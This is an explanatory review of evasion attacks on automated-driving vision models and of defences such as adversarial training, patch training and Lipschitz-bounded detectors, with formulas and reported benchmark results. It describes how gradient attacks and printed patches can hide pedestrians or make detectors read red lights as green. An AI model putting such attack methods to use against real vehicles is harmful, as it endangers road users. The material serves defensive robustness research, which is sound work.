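# Adversarial training and training data as defences for driving vision models against evasion attacks

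## What an evasion attack on a driving model is, and how robustness is measured

Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems use neural networks to identify lanes, signs and pedestrians in camera images so that a planner can act on them. These networks learn from labelled examples, and their weights normally stay fixed while the car drives. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained network during use, causing a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change may be noise over the whole image, too faint for a person to notice, or a visible sticker on a stop sign. The attacker does not alter the training data or the weights, unlike someone who poisons the data or plants a backdoor before the model goes into service.

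Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and trajectory prediction among the tasks exposed to adversarial examples. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, point out that planning builds on perception, so a misread object can lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. Developers can try to harden the network by training it on adversarial examples or on more, and more varied, ordinary data. To judge either defence, one needs to know exactly what the attacker does and how to measure the damage.

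### Five tasks and their failures

Sign classification is the simplest case. The network receives a cropped picture of a sign and returns one label from a fixed list, so the output is right or wrong. Much of the work uses GTSRB, a German collection of sign photographs, or LISA, an American one.

An object detector must put a box around each object in a scene, name it and assign a confidence score, so an attack can make it fail in several ways. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by outcome: the detector misses a real object, detects one that doesn't exist, gives an object the wrong name, or puts the box in the wrong place. These errors have very different consequences for a car. Missing a pedestrian can lead to a collision, whereas detecting one who isn't there can lead to needless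 braking.

A segmentation model assigns every pixel a class such as road, kerb or car. It makes an error when it labels a region with the wrong class, and the usual score is the overlap between predicted and true regions.

Steering models predict an angle rather than a class, so researchers must decide how large a deviation counts as a failure. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used angles scaled from −1 to 1 and counted an attack as successful when it moved the prediction by more than 0.3. That threshold was about three times the normal error of their three networks, which had root-mean-square errors of 0.09 to 0.11 on road footage released by Udacity. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) treats steering both as an angle and as a choice between left, straight and right. In one attacked frame from that paper,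 the predicted angle went from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. This two-degree change crosses the line between a turn and "straight", which lies at 3.75 degrees once the paper's scaling is undone, but it would not count as a success under a stricter cutoff on the angle.

Trajectory prediction models mainly use the recent coordinates of nearby vehicles, rather than images, to predict those vehicles' future coordinates. An attacker perturbs this input by driving a slightly odd path. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) let each position move by at most one metre, which keeps a centred car inside its 3.7-metre lane, and kept speed and acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's mean. Prediction error is usually measured by average displacement error (the mean distance between predicted and true positions)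 and final displacement error (the distance at the last time step). Zhang and colleagues assumed that the car's decisions are likely to change once the average deviation reaches half a lane width, about 1.85 metres, and 62.2% of their attacks exceeded this threshold. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) argues that these measures were designed for benign conditions and that a large average error does not necessarily lead to a collision.

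### The attacker's optimisation problem

Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct answer $y$. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image $x$ to raise the same loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Ordinary images store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps. The same budget sometimes appears as 8 or 0.031.

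This version is untargeted, since any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. *UniAda* (2026) applies this to steering, where the target is a direction. For example, the attacker can push the predicted value up so that the car turns right. When attacking a detector, the attacker also chooses which part of the loss to raise, because the usual loss adds up separate terms for the object's class, the position of its box and whether an object is there.

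The cheapest way to attack the problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM discards the gradient's size, keeps its sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget in one step. That works well where the loss is nearly a straight slope. Where it curves, a single long step can overshoot, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

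$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Each step has size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from as many as 100,000 random starting points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will rarely do much better than PGD. This is a conjecture supported by experiments on small images (handwritten digits and the ten-class photo set CIFAR-10), and another attack might still find rarer points with higher loss.

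Why should changes this small matter? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with a linear model, where one can do the sum by hand. Let the score be $w \cdot x$, one weight per pixel. The worst permitted change moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score shifts by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If a model has 10,000 weights with an average absolute value of 0.01, their absolute values sum to 100, and an attack with $\epsilon$ = 8/255 shifts the score by about 3.1. Under the usual logistic conversion, a score of 1.5 for "stop sign" corresponds to a probability of 82%. The attack lowers that score to about −1.6 and the probability to 16%, without changing any pixel by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If all the weights have equal size,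 noise typically shifts the score by about 0.03, a hundred times less than the attack does. Testing a network on images with random noise therefore reveals little about its resistance to attack.

The sum is exact only for linear scores. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same mechanism to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted that assumption by showing that the path from a clean image to its FGSM version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network. Linearity therefore explains at best part of why FGSM works on deep networks.

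Patch attacks limit the area and position of the pixels an attacker can change, but not how much each pixel changes. This suits the physical world, where a person can print a sticker but cannot add faint noise to everything a camera records. A printed patch also has to work from many angles and distances, so *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) optimises a single patch over many images, with rotations and changes of scale, and adds a term that rewards smoothness. The paper's main patches hide people from pedestrian detectors, while other patches make a detector report an object that is not there. In photographs of printed patches, the effect weakened as the camera moved back, and average precision (a detection score explained below) recovered from 60% to 85%.

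### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the gradients above directly. In a transfer attack, an attacker without them trains a stand-in model, attacks that, and uses the resulting images against the real target. Against the steering networks of Deng and colleagues, four of five white-box attacks succeeded about 98% of the time, and the fifth, an iterated FGSM with a small budget, succeeded 36% of the time. Without knowledge of the model, the average success rate fell to about 4%. Deng and colleagues concluded that manufacturers should keep model details confidential. Confidentiality looks weak as a main defence, because *STEP* (2025), a benchmark of trajectory predictors, reports that large models are very susceptible even to attacks computed against a different model, and anyone who owns the vehicle owns the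 hardware that stores the weights.

A defended model should be tested with an adaptive attack, which is recomputed against that model and takes the defence into account. In the linear example, suppose retraining flips the sign of a quarter of the weights without changing their sizes. The old perturbation, aligned with the old signs, now shifts the score by only 1.6, but a recomputed one still shifts it by 3.1. A test with the stored images would make the model look half as vulnerable as before, although its vulnerability has not changed.

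This also happens in real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD examples and then attacked it with images computed by several methods, all with a budget of 8.

| Where the attack images came from | Accuracy of the defended classifier |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| Undefended copy, 7 PGD steps | 86.0% |
| Separately trained defended copy, 7 PGD steps | 64.2% |
| The classifier itself, 7 PGD steps | 50.0% |
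| The classifier itself, 20 PGD steps | 45.8% |

Attacks lower this classifier's accuracy by at least forty percentage points, but a test using only images from the undefended copy would show a drop of about one point.

Even white-box tests can overstate robustness if the defence works by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect, for example by adding a processing step with no usable derivative. They computed the gradient through a smooth approximation, or averaged it over the defence's randomness, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They also list warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterated one, a transfer attack beats a white-box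 one, or accuracy stays above zero when the attacker's budget is unlimited. Researchers later began testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence, but not always well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, and found that no single strategy would have broken them all. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack.

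### When the measures disagree

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right under a stated attack with a stated budget, and it cannot be interpreted without both details. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct outputs that the attack makes incorrect.

Robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) and attack success rate can rank two models in opposite orders. Model A reads 90 of 100 signs correctly without an attack and 45 under attack, while model B reads 60 and 40. Assuming the attack never corrects a wrong answer, its success rate is 50% against A and 33% against B. A buyer who went by success rate would choose B, which misreads five more signs per hundred than A under attack and thirty more without one. A defence can lower the attack success rate simply by making the model misread fragile cases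 even without an attack, so clean and robust accuracy should be reported together.

Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which also covers finding and placing objects. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box enough, commonly when the shared area is at least half of the combined area. Lowering the confidence threshold lets a detector find more of the real objects (higher recall) but usually adds false alarms (lower precision). Average precision summarises that trade-off for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. Against the hiding patches of Zheng and colleagues, eleven undefended detectors had an overall average precision of 30.7% for people, ranging from 4.6% for the worst detector to 65.1% for the best. A result on one detector is therefore weak evidence about another.

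mAP falls both when a detector misses objects and when it mislabels them. To tell these errors apart, Winter and colleagues add a version of mAP that merges all classes into one, and a ratio that counts how many real objects the detector both finds and labels correctly. An attack that causes mislabelling lowers the ratio but has little effect on the merged mAP, while an attack that makes the detector miss objects lowers both.

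Success rates for detectors are even harder to compare, because papers define both success and the attack budget differently. For one attack in the survey by Winter and colleagues, an image counts as a success when the victim object takes on the chosen label with an overlap above 0.3. For another, the overlap must be 0.5 and the confidence must pass a threshold that varies by detector. The budget $\epsilon$ caps the total change in one method and the change at each step in another, and a third method run with $\epsilon$ = 5 produced changes of 7.

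Proposals for raising robust accuracy in driving networks differ mainly over what the training set should contain. One view is that the network must train on attacks, regenerated as it learns, so that training lowers the worst-case loss within the budget instead of the ordinary loss. Another is that a larger and more varied set of ordinary driving images will remove much of the weakness without any attacks in training. A third is that training should combine both, because adversarial training works properly only with far more data.

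## The case for adversarial training in object detectors

Standard training lowers the average loss on the training images, but a network can do well on those images and still fail on ones that differ by a few brightness steps. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this failure to the training objective. They argued that a deep network can represent a function that resists small changes, but that the training procedure has to favour such a function. Proponents of adversarial training conclude that a model should train on the worst inputs it may encounter. They would train a car's detector on street scenes altered, within a stated limit, to make it miss a pedestrian, until it detects the pedestrian despite the changes.

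Adversarial training differs from ordinary data augmentation, in which developers flip, crop or darken images to imitate variations a camera will record. Adversarial examples almost never arise by chance, but they are useful because they expose where the network fails. Random noise is a poor substitute. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise as large as the attack's changes, the networks still misclassified 86% or 90% of FGSM images, depending on the kind of noise.

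### From one-step attacks to a min-max objective

Early attempts to mix adversarial examples into training needed a costly optimisation for every example. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on the average of two losses:

$$\tfrac12 L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12 L\big(\theta,\ x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed the attack as the weights changed, rather than training the network on a fixed set of altered images. On handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to a quarter of its range, adversarial training cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9% when the attack was recomputed against the trained network. Images computed on an undefended network caused slightly more errors, 19.6%. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign, so the 17.9% figure probably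 makes the defence look stronger than it is.

Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean half of the loss and wrote down the worst case as the goal:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the previous section. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding the weights that minimise the average loss under attack, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to Abraham Wald's work in statistics from 1939 onwards.

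In practice the developer alternates between the two problems:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget, hold the weights fixed, and take several PGD steps that raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original, correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.
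5. Discard the altered images and return to step 1, because the next attack has to target the new weights.

Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst image changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact worst image, because lowering the loss at that image then also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues used the theorem as a guide, and the loss on freshly attacked training images fell steadily in their experiments.

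The objective is attractive because a small enough worst-case loss for an image guarantees that no permitted change can fool the network on that image. But the guarantee depends on step 2 finding the worst image, or something close to it. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle only the narrow range of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained on PGD images learned to give every digit the same label. Detector researchers have often used one-step attacks in training to save time, so the FGSM failure is directly relevant to their results.

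### Losses that pull in different directions

An attacker has one loss to raise in a classifier, but a detector has separate losses for class and box position. Detectors of the YOLO family add a third for objectness, the network's confidence that a box contains an object. The same base network feeds all of these outputs. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, attacked a standard detector through one loss at a time and found that attacking either the class loss or the box loss worsened both the labels and the boxes.

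The two gradients still differed in size and direction for many pixels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that brightening one pixel slightly would raise the class loss by 3 units and lower the box loss by 5. FGSM applied to the summed loss would darken that pixel, raising the box loss but lowering the class loss. Over thousands of such pixels, one step on the summed loss may produce an image that is only a weak attack on either task.

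Zhang and Wang therefore attack each loss separately and let the total loss decide which result to train on:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\bar x\,\in\,S_{\text{cls}}\cup S_{\text{loc}}} L(\theta,\bar x,y,b)$$

Here $b$ is the true box, $S_{\text{cls}}$ is the set of images within the budget that maximise the class loss, and $S_{\text{loc}}$ is the same for the box loss. The algorithm approximates each set with a single FGSM step from a shared random starting point. One training step might look like this, with all loss values invented:

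| Version of the image | Class loss | Box loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| After one step up the class loss | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| After one step up the box loss | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The class attack gives the higher total, so the detector trains on that version and the algorithm discards the other. By the time the same photograph is used again, the weights have changed, and the totals might be 2.0 for the class attack and 2.3 for the box attack. The detector then trains on the box version.

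The images in $S_{\text{cls}}$ and $S_{\text{loc}}$ all lie within the ordinary budget, so the highest total loss among them cannot exceed the highest total loss within that budget. An attacker who could solve the full problem exactly would gain nothing from restricting the search to these sets. Any benefit has to come from the approximation, when two separate single steps happen to find an image with a higher total loss than one combined step does.

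Zhang and Wang found a large benefit in their own experiments. They used SSD, a fast detector that predicts boxes and classes in one pass, and Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes of object. mAP in this section uses the common half-overlap rule. With a budget of 8 and attacks recomputed against each detector, the undefended SSD fell from 72.1 mAP to 1.5 under the class attack and 0.0 under the box attack. Under the same two attacks, their method scored 29.1 and 31.9, while plain adversarial training on the summed loss scored 18.3 and 27.2. On unaltered images, mAP fell to 48.0 with their method, a loss of 24 points, and to 38.7 with plain adversarial training. Under transfer attacks from other detectors, the SSD defended with their method scored about 49, a point above its score on unaltered images, which again shows that transfer tests reveal little.

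Oddly, in Zhang and Wang's results, detectors trained on a single type of attack resisted that attack less well than detectors trained on the other type. Under class attacks, the detector trained only on class attacks scored 21.8, and the one trained only on box attacks scored 23.7. Under box attacks, the box-trained detector scored 26.5 and the class-trained one 32.2. Overfitting to one-step images could explain this, but the scores stayed fairly stable when Zhang and Wang attacked with more PGD steps, which counts against that explanation.

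### Objectness in street scenes

Pascal VOC is not a driving dataset, though it contains cars and people. Choi and Tian (2022) studied adversarial training on driving scenes in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*. They used KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, and COCO_traffic, a subset of the photo collection MS-COCO with eight classes such as bus, traffic light and stop sign. Their detector, YOLOv4, scored 80.10 mAP on clean KITTI images and 66.10 on clean COCO_traffic images.

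They argued that earlier work had overlooked objectness. With ten PGD steps and a budget of 8, attacks on the box loss or the class loss alone lowered the undefended detector's score on KITTI by about 10 points, while an attack on objectness lowered it by 55.8 and filled the picture with false detections. The paper bases its claim that the objectness attack is 45 points more effective on this comparison. But an attack on the sum of all three losses lowered the score by 55.5 points, so an attacker who didn't know about the objectness attack could do almost as well. The two attacks were also close on COCO_traffic, with drops of 47.1 and 46.9 points.

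Their defence extends Zhang and Wang's method. It computes three one-step attacks per image, one for each loss, and keeps the one with the highest total loss. Unlike Zhang and Wang, they also keep the clean image in training and lower the sum of the clean and attacked losses. They trained several versions with a budget of 4 and tested them with ten-step PGD at the same budget. The paper describes its attacks as white-box, which should mean that Choi and Tian recomputed them against each defended detector, though it does not spell this out. Under the objectness attack, the detectors scored as follows (mAP):

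| What YOLOv4 trained on | KITTI | COCO_traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 28.43 | 22.17 |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 39.65 | 34.58 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 36.13 | 33.26 |
| Attacks on objectness only | 49.43 | 33.30 |
| Worst of the three attacks | 42.26 | 34.77 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 21 and 12 points, which compare the best defended detector on each dataset with the undefended one. Most of that gain comes from adversarial training of any kind. Compared with plain adversarial training on the summed loss, the best objectness-aware version gains 9.8 points on KITTI and 0.2 on COCO_traffic, and 0.2 is too small to support any claim. The best version on KITTI trains on objectness attacks alone, so it is not the proposed algorithm, and on COCO_traffic it does 1.3 points worse than plain adversarial training.

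Choi and Tian suggest that the class and box gradients conflict more on KITTI, so training on objectness, which overlaps with both, helps there. Their evidence is a plot of attacks on one typical KITTI image. One dataset is also about nineteen times larger than the other (71,536 training images against roughly 3,700), which could matter just as much.

The paper gives clean mAP only for the undefended detectors, so it is unknown how much the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The published figures are consistent with a KITTI detector that scores 49 under attack and 78 without one, which would be attractive, but also with one whose score without an attack is only 55, which would miss or misplace far more objects on every normal drive.

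### What stronger tests left standing

Testing a defended detector well is difficult, even when the attack is recomputed against it. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023; journal version 2025), Li, Chen and Hu noted that earlier detector papers had tested with FGSM or with PGD steps as large as the whole budget. With PGD steps that large, a pixel can reach only the middle and edges of its permitted range, not the values in between. Li, Chen and Hu cut the step to a quarter of the budget, took 20 steps, and recomputed the attack against each defended detector.

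One defence, AARD, failed when it was re-tested. It adds a component to tell attacked images from clean ones, and its reported score on Pascal VOC under a class attack was 41.5 mAP. The re-test used the same attack budget and the inventors' released code and weights, but AARD scored 0.7, below the undefended detector's 1.3. Li, Chen and Hu found that the added component recognised only large perturbations, and that an attack could evade it by taking several small steps. AARD had seemed to provide robustness with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images, where it scored 75.4 against the undefended detector's 76.2.

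Zhang and Wang's method survived as a form of adversarial training, but its advantage over the plain form did not. Three papers have now compared the two on four combinations of detector and data:

| Study, detector and data | Attack | Plain adversarial training | Zhang and Wang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang, SSD, Pascal VOC | Class loss | 18.3 | 29.1 |
| Choi and Tian, YOLOv4, KITTI | Summed loss | 40.7 | 35.9 |
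| Choi and Tian, YOLOv4, COCO_traffic | Summed loss | 33.4 | 33.2 |
| Li, Chen and Hu, SSD, Pascal VOC | Class loss | 20.7 | 19.6 |
| Li, Chen and Hu, Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | Class loss | 19.0 | 18.2 |

Only the study that introduced separate attacks found a clear gain from them. Its detectors started from random weights, whereas those in the later studies started from networks already trained on clean images, so separate attacks may help mainly when early training is difficult. On this evidence, a developer with a pre-trained detector has little reason to prefer this more elaborate method.

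Li, Chen and Hu got a much larger improvement by changing the starting weights. Developers usually take a detector's backbone, the part that extracts visual features, from a classifier trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, and then train the whole detector on their own images. Earlier defences used adversarial training only in the second stage. Li, Chen and Hu started from a backbone that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. This change alone raised the score of a Faster R-CNN detector (a slower design that proposes regions and then examines them) from 19.0 to 29.0 mAP under the class attack at a budget of 8, and from 58.5 to 64.7 on clean images. A different optimiser and a lower learning rate for the backbone raised these scores to 32.2 and 69.7. The undefended detector scored 0.1 under attack and 80.4 on clean images.

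The backbone's learning rate mattered a great deal. Training the backbone at the full rate with the same optimiser reduced the score under attack from 32.2 to 21.2, apparently because the second stage overwrote what the backbone had learned in the first. Freezing the backbone gave a score of 30.0, which suggests that most of the robustness was already present before the detector was trained on Pascal VOC.

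On MS-COCO, with an attack budget of 4, three quite different detector designs with the same robust backbone scored between 25 and 28 mAP under the class attack. A stronger backbone raised all three to about 32. If this carries over to street scenes, makers of driving systems could reuse one robust backbone in several detectors. Small objects remain a serious weakness. On a stricter score that averages over tighter overlaps, the three designs scored 5 to 6 points on small objects under attack, compared with 22 to 27 on large ones. In driving images, small objects are often pedestrians and signs that are still far away, when there is the most time to react.

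These results all concern faint noise spread over the whole image, and training on such noise can make a detector more vulnerable to stickers. *PBCAT* (2025), which trains detectors on patches, reports that one detector did worse against a patch attack after training on whole-image noise than with no defence. In *AdROD* (2026), Wu, Guo and colleagues object more generally that adversarial training can overfit to the attacks it uses, and they train their own driving detectors only on clean images.

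### Bounding the network's sensitivity instead

The same objection led Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, to build the limit into the network. A network $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of $K$ if its output never moves more than $K$ times as far as its input:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Distance here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, rather than the largest change to any single pixel. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant, so a network made entirely of layers with constant 1 has a constant of at most 1. LipSSD replaces the convolutions in an SSD detector with near-orthogonal ones, which keep the constant at 1 without shrinking the gradients that the network uses to learn.

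As an invented example, suppose such a network scores "car" 0.5 higher than "background", and an attacker may change the image by a length of up to 0.3. The gap between the two scores can then shrink by at most $\sqrt2\times0.3\approx0.42$, so "car" still scores higher under any such attack. LipSSD does not offer this guarantee for whole detections, because Lébé and colleagues left the part that predicts boxes unbounded and the filtering of overlapping boxes complicates any proof. They measured robustness with white-box attacks, which they recomputed for each model and ran for 40 to 100 steps.

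They also compared their approach with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training method on Pascal VOC. The attacks had a Euclidean budget of 5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 300-by-300 colour image, that is about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255 per value. DAG is an older attack that works through the class labels, and the last three attacks are designed to make objects appear, vanish or change their label.

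| SSD version | Clean | Class loss | Box loss | DAG | Appear | Vanish | Relabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| Bounded | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| Bounded and adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

Adversarial training scores much higher than the bounded design under every attack, with nearly the same clean score. Adding the bounded design to adversarial training lowers the score by a few points against the class and box attacks, which were used in training, and raises it against the other four. The paper's headline gain of up to 15 points on unseen attacks comes from the relabelling attack, and the gain on the other three is between 2 and 5 points.

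This comparison somewhat understates the robustness of the bounded design. The table shows the version with a looser bound, which Lébé and colleagues chose because it keeps more clean accuracy on Pascal VOC. Their strict version, which had a clean score of 56.6, did better than the loose one under all six attacks at a budget of 3, but they left it out of the comparison with adversarial training.

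The adversarially trained detector was also sensitive to its set-up. Zhang and Wang's original used batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales signals inside the network. A version that kept this step scored 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under the class attack, while the version without it scored 64.1 and 16.8. The paper also mentions a change of optimiser, so batch normalisation may not be the only cause. Some of the 24 points of clean mAP that Zhang and Wang gave up in 2019 may therefore have come from details of the training rather than from adversarial training itself.

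The bounded detectors look much better on KITTI. Under the class attack, the undefended SSD fell from 79.8 mAP to 22.9. The loosely bounded version scored 80.0 on clean images and 53.8 under attack, and the strict version scored 76.8 and 65.3. However, the attack budget was small. A Euclidean length of 1, spread evenly over the 1024-by-1024 images in this test, changes each value by about a seventh of one brightness step. An attacker could concentrate the change in a 50-by-50 region and alter each value there by about three steps, but this is still far weaker than the attacks in the other studies, which allowed 4 or 8 steps for every pixel. With a Euclidean budget of 3 and an attack on the box loss, the strict version kept 48.9 mAP and the undefended detector 7.0.

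Lébé and colleagues did not adversarially train any detector on KITTI, so their results do not show which defence works better on street scenes. Bounded networks take about twice as long to train as a standard SSD, and their orthogonality constraint rules out starting from existing pre-trained weights. Li, Chen and Hu got their largest gain from such weights, so combining the two approaches would first require training a bounded backbone on ImageNet.

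## Adversarial training against patches and altered road signs

Training on faint noise may not protect a network against a sticker on a sign, because the two attacks have different limits. The linear model from the first section shows why. Suppose two networks each have 10,000 weights whose absolute values add up to 100. In the first, all the weights are the same size. In the second, half of the total comes from weights in a region covering 1% of the image. Noise with a budget of 8/255 can shift either network's score by 3.1, so training against noise does not favour either one. A patch over that region can change each pixel from mid-grey to black or white, which shifts the first network's score by 0.5 and the second's by 25.

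Experiments on real networks have produced mixed results. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that adversarial training with PGD did little against three well-known physical attacks on classifiers. Training on images that contained a small adversarial rectangle worked much better. In the *PBCAT* tests on detectors, noise training helped two designs against a patch attack but made a third more vulnerable.

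### What changes in the training loop

Patch-based adversarial training keeps the min-max form but gives the inner attacker different powers. Let $A(x,p,r)$ be the image $x$ with patch $p$ pasted onto it, where $r$ is a random draw of place, size, angle and lighting. For a single sticker that has to work in many scenes, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\big[L(\theta, A(x,p,r), y)\big]$$

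The attacker must choose $p$ before knowing the image or the draw, so the pattern, called a universal patch, has to work on average across both. Its pixels can take any valid colour, and the attacker computes their gradient by backpropagating through the pasting step.

The random draws imitate what a camera would record and stop the network from learning to ignore one fixed spot. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2021), in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, scaled each patch to between 5% and 25% of the image and rotated it by up to 20 degrees. If the patch always sits at the same point on an object, a detector can also use it to work out where the bounding box should go, so the *PBCAT* method draws a random position inside each box. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training Against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, worked with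 classifiers and optimised the patch's location as well as its content. Searching for the worst location takes extra passes through the network, and in a street scene the search would have to cover every object.

### Storing patches instead of starting again

A universal patch takes a lot of computation because it has to work on many images. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, used 2,500 steps, each on a batch of 64 images, to attack a small image classifier. Standard training of that classifier took about 11 hours on one graphics processor. By a rough calculation, computing a new patch of that quality before every weight update would increase the training time to more than a year.

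Earlier methods reduced the computation by generating some patches in advance, or by keeping one patch and adjusting it slightly at each update, but networks overfitted to these patches. The classifier trained with a single evolving patch kept 41% accuracy against patches that started from random noise, but only 9% against the worst of four kinds of attack.

Meta Adversarial Training keeps a whole collection of patches and updates them along with the network. Each stored patch has its own fixed target class and step size, so that the patches do not all exploit the same weakness. One training step runs as follows:

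1. Pick a stored patch $\Xi$ and paste it at a random place in a training image.
2. Improve it with a few gradient steps (three or five in the main experiments) towards its target class, which gives a stronger patch $\xi$.
3. Train the network on the image with patch $\xi$ and the correct label.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one: $\Xi \leftarrow 0.75\,\Xi + 0.25\,\xi$.

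This saves time because one update barely changes the network, so a patch that was strong before it needs only a small correction. Step 4 moves only part of the way toward $\xi$ because $\xi$ fits one image. Training the classifier took about two days, an hour more than ordinary adversarial training with the same number of attack steps. Its accuracy under the worst attack was 53%, against 2% for standard training, and its clean accuracy rose from 55% to 59%. The images were only 64 pixels wide and came from 200 everyday classes, and the patch covered 14% of each image.

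Metzen and colleagues also trained YOLOv3 detectors on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset. The patch covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a light. They recomputed patches against each detector, using 4,000 steps and many attack settings, and reported the worst result (all figures in per cent):

| Training | Clean recall | Attacked recall | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
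| Standard | 47 | 37 | 41 | 9 |
| One evolving patch | 47 | 45 | 41 | 26 |
| Ten stored patches, started from noise | 45 | 43 | 41 | 35 |
| Ten stored patches, started from image crops | 45 | 42 | 41 | 38 |

The patches harmed the undefended detector mostly by making it report lights that were not there, which lowers mAP but not recall. Training with stored patches removed nearly all of this effect. However, the detectors are weak: even without an attack, they find fewer than half of the lights under a lenient rule that accepts a box with only 10% overlap. The Bosch experiment also placed its patches at random. It did not test an attack like the one in *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025), which put a printed patch directly under each traffic light and made detectors label red lights as green.

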